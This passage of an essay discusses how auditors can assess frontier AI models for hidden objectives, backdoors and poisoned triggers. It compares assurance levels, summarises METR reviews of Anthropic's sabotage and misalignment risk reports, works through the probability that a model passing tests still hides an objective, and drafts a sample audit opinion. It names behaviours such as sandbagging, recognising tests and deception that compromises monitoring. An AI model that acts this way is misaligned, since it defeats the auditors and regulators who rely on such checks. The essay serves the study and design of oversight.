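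They could put the question to models from several unrelated developers. But good advisers often disagree, so different answers would not reliably indicate tampering. Agreement would be only weak evidence against tampering, since the models may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages. Rewording the question would take little effort and would disable a trigger that depends on exact characters, such as a digital signature. But a model with a hidden loyalty to one of the companies would still recognise that company's name.

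## Writing an audit opinion on a frontier AI model

A minister who can neither check a model's advice nor disguise the question has to rely on someone else's judgement of the model, such as an auditor's. Readers of an audit opinion need to know how thoroughly the auditor examined the model and how much the auditor accepted without checking. Common Criteria certificates convey some of this through evaluation assurance levels (EALs). The four AI assurance levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues have the same purpose.

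### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues give the cost estimates in the table "with very high uncertainty". The last column lists the EALs at which an evaluator sees roughly comparable evidence, a comparison that is not part of their proposal.

| Level | Access | Main methods | Time and cost | What auditors cannot detect | Nearest EALs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests, some adversarial testing, interviews about governance | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | EAL1–EAL2 |
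| AAL-2, moderate | A partial view of the internals; samples of training logs and data; safety cases; incident records | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive adversarial testing, checks for sandbagging, confirming that customers get the audited model | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | EAL2–EAL4 |
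| AAL-3, high | All weights, training data and computing records; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, extensive interpretability research, review of major decisions as they happen | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware | EAL5–EAL6 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several independent teams, destructive tests of sample chips, rewards for whistleblowers | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | None |

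In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

AALs correspond only loosely to EALs. An EAL applies to one product, whereas auditors at AAL-2 and above also study the company, because a good result for its best-known model could mislead readers if staff use a riskier one internally. Higher EALs also require the developer to supply more formal descriptions and proofs, while at higher AALs the auditor trusts the developer less. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and an AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company is not actively lying. At AAL-4, the conclusions should hold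 even if a well-funded company takes every opportunity to cheat.

### Whose deception?

This progression is suited to detecting a backdoor that the developer has planted. The developer would have to hide a training run, falsify a log or swap the weights, and auditors at the higher levels have a fair chance of noticing. It is much less suited to detecting an objective that arose in training, because the developer may not know about it.

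Brundage and colleagues include misalignment among the risks that audits should cover, and they list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques as a remaining uncertainty at AAL-3. But their account of what auditors cannot detect at AAL-4 mentions only new evasion techniques and cryptographic flaws. It should also include a model objective that the company doesn't know about, since inspections, hardware checks and whistleblowers would do little to reveal one. Their four sample conclusions don't cover this either, as they concern help with cyberattacks, release procedures, undisclosed training runs and restrictions on fine-tuning.

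A reader could easily take "very high assurance" to apply to the model as well as the company. Auditors could avoid this by separately rating their ability to detect deception by the company and their ability to detect hidden behaviour in the model. The second rating would probably be low for today's frontier models, even if the company gave auditors access to everything.

### When the developer refuses access

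*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses another four-point scale. The lowest grade means the assessor had too little access to perform the evaluation. The second means the assessor had adequate access but the system falls short of basic industry expectations. The third is for systems that meet those expectations, and the highest is for systems that also follow best practice. The researchers tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents and one that helps to allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They call the results exploratory, and neither tool is a frontier model.

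Ranking refusal below failure makes sense because a developer that expected to fail would refuse access if refusing earned a better grade. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification.

But a developer may have a legitimate reason to withhold evidence, such as privacy law or export controls, and a low grade doesn't tell readers what was missing. The opinion should therefore name the missing evidence and the conclusion the auditor couldn't reach without it. In the dispute over Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, Faisal reports that safety groups consider the access too limited to judge anything. If that access isn't expanded, Apollo's report should state the limits on access next to its conclusion.

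### What reviewers have concluded so far

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. These reviews are the closest things to published audits. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, which received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic, agreed with this conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

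Some of METR's later reviews have features an audit opinion could copy. In March 2026, METR published separate reviews of two dated versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and promised another if changes to the public version affected METR's opinion (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives the exact dates of the assessment and states whether redacted information mattered to the conclusions.

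In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Auditors should also report these two judgments separately, because a claim can be true even if the developer has not shown it.

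By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. They also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions.

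METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A company's right to veto reviews matters because readers of the published ones cannot know how many others it blocked. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that both companies had sought control over what evaluators publish. OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results.

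The conclusions about catastrophe are also weaker than a claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model could have a hidden objective and still pose little risk, because it lacks the ability to do much harm or because monitors would probably stop it.

### How much a clean result tells the auditor

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer in one place, where it claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. The first three are mostly reasons to expect, before testing the finished models, that a problem is unlikely. The alignment assessment adds evidence from tests.

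An example with illustrative numbers shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose that 2% of models like the one under audit have a hidden objective, that no test can find a tenth of these objectives, and that the auditor's tests find 75% of the rest. Suppose also that the tests never raise a false alarm. Among 10,000 such models:

- 9,800 have no hidden objective, and all of them pass;
- 20 have an objective that no test can find, and they pass too;
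- 180 have an objective that a test could find, of which the auditor finds 135 and misses 45.

Of the 9,865 models that pass, 65 have a hidden objective, so the chance that a model with a clean result has one is about 0.66%. Perfect tests would also find the 45 that the auditor missed, but 20 of the remaining 9,820 models, about 0.2%, would still have a hidden objective.

In general, let h be the chance of a hidden objective before testing, u the share of objectives that no test can find, and d the share of the others that the auditor finds. The tests miss an objective with probability

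m = u + (1 − u)(1 − d)

and the chance of a hidden objective after a clean result is

hm / (hm + 1 − h)

In the example, m is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325.

The next table changes one or two of the numbers at a time. The last two rows assume that planted objectives make up half of the original 2% and that records of the training run rule them out completely.

| Case | Chance before testing | Share no test can find | Share of the rest found | Chance after a clean result |
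|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 10% | 75% | 0.66% |
| Perfect tests | 2% | 10% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Weaker tests | 2% | 10% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Records rule out planting | 1% | 10% | 75% | 0.33% |
| Records rule out planting, and all the unfindable objectives were planted | 1% | 0% | 75% | 0.25% |

Provenance evidence can lower the part of the 2% that represents planting. It may also lower the share that no test can find, because good records could expose the tampering behind a cryptographic backdoor. Records improve the result in the last row almost as much as perfect tests do in the second row.

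Records provide much less assurance about objectives that arise in training. They might show that a faulty grader rewarded deception, which should raise the auditor's estimate, but they cannot bring that estimate close to zero. If the whole 2% came from training rather than planting, perfect proof of an honest run would leave the final figure at 0.66%. Records also cannot show that the tests find 75% of objectives. That figure has to come from exercises with planted faults, and it may be too high for objectives that nobody planted.

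The 2% starting estimate has the least support, because nobody has measured how often frontier models have hidden objectives. A reader who starts at 20% would end at about 7.5% after the same clean result. The two readers can still agree on what the tests contributed, because under the formula a clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by m, whatever the starting estimate. The auditor's tests reduce the odds to about a third of their starting value, and perfect tests would reduce them to a tenth.

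False alarms would make an alarm much weaker evidence of a hidden objective, though they would hardly affect what a clean result means. If the tests also flagged 10% of the models without a hidden objective, there would be 980 false alarms and 135 correct ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct. An auditor should therefore investigate an alarm before reporting that the model has a hidden objective.

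### Two opinions on the same evidence

Suppose an auditor spends ten weeks on a fictional Model M and finds nothing. An auditor who overclaims might write:

> The auditor tested Model M thoroughly for ten weeks. Model M contains no hidden objective and is safe to use.

With the numbers from the example, the claim about hidden objectives would be true of about 993 in every 1,000 models that passed, but also of 980 in every 1,000 untested models. Most of the support for the claim comes from the guess of 2%, which the opinion doesn't mention.

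A supportable opinion on the same evidence is longer. All the details are invented.

> The auditor examined version 4.1 of Model M, identified by the hash in the appendix, with the instructions, filters and tools that customers had on 4 January 2027. The auditor investigated whether this version pursues an objective that the developer has not disclosed. The audit did not cover the developer's other models or versions that customers have fine-tuned. From 4 January to 12 March 2027 the auditor had the weights, a version without filters and most of the training records. The developer did not provide logs for the last two weeks of training, so the auditor gives no opinion on whether anyone tampered with the model in that period. The auditor tested the model with invented scenarios and replayed customer requests, searched for triggers, examined activations and retrained copies of the model. In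 a blind trial of the same methods, the auditor found 45 of 60 objectives that a separate team had planted in copies of this model, and wrongly flagged none of 20 clean copies. The true detection rate for such objectives probably lies between 63% and 84%. The rate for objectives that arise in training is unknown and may be lower. The auditor found no evidence that the examined version pursues an undisclosed objective, but these methods could not have found every such objective. The model behaved similarly in the invented scenarios and the replayed requests, but the auditor could not establish how often it recognised a test. This opinion depends on the developer having supplied genuine records. It expires on 12 September 2027, and becomes void earlier if the developer changes the weights, instructions or filters, gives the model new tools, or learns of an incident that suggests an undisclosed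 objective, or if anyone shows that the records were false.

This opinion leaves out the 0.66% figure because it depends on a starting estimate of 2% that was not measured. It reports the detection rate so that readers can do the calculation with their own estimate. It mentions the missing logs next to the conclusion they affect.

The full report would also state the assurance level, explain the auditor's reasoning and recommend improvements, as Brundage and colleagues propose. They would let the company publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. A named person should sign the opinion, since they also mention evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves the results.

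### Would a regulator have any use for it?

A regulator might object that this opinion is useless. Officials have to decide whether a company may release a model, and they cannot decide from "no evidence" followed by a page of conditions. The developer will quote the favourable sentence in its advertising, and few people will read the rest. Financial auditors already have this problem. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between the public, which believes that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, and auditors, who promise only reasonable assurance.

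Security certifiers can reply that their certificates are just as hedged and that governments use them every day. Federal buyers of cryptographic modules still know what to buy, because a separate rule requires them to use validated modules. The laboratory reports the evidence, and the government decides how much is enough for each purpose.

An AI regulator could write similar rules. It might allow a model to summarise public documents after an AAL-1 audit. For a model that writes the training code for its successor, it might require access to the weights, complete training logs and a detection rate of at least 70% in a blind trial against a skilled red team. Model M would fail the second rule because of the missing logs, and the developer would know what to provide. A company's directors could also use the opinion this way. According to Stan, the six companies in the White House accord aim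 to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Such a committee could ask for the logs.

This reply is convincing about the form of the opinion but less so about how much protection the rule would provide. Infineon's certified chips also came with carefully worded certificates, yet a serious flaw in the chips went unnoticed for more than 14 years. A regulator can choose 70% as a threshold, but nobody yet knows whether models that pass such an audit have fewer hidden objectives that arose in training. If even a small remaining chance of a hidden objective is unacceptable for some use, the regulator should restrict what the model can do in that use, because a more confidently worded opinion would not make the model safer.
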